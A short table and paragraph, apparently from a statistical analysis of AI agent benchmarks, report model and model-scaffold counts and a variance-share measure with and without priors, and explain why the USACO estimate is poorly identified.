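| Benchmark | Models | Model–scaffold pairs | G with priors | G without priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 34 | 56 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
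| GAIA | 21 | 34 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 24 | 26 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| AssistantBench | 18 | 30 | 0.18 | 0 |
| USACO | 13 | 14 | 0.38 | 0 |

The USACO data include two scaffolds, but only one of the 13 models ran in both. Separating the model effect from the model-by-scaffold interaction therefore depends almost entirely on that model and the priors. The two effects have identical priors, so with no data the median ceiling would be 0.5. The estimate without priors is no more trustworthy, because small samples often produce variance estimates of zero by chance. Running each of the other 12 models in the scaffold it hasn't used would provide the missing comparisons.
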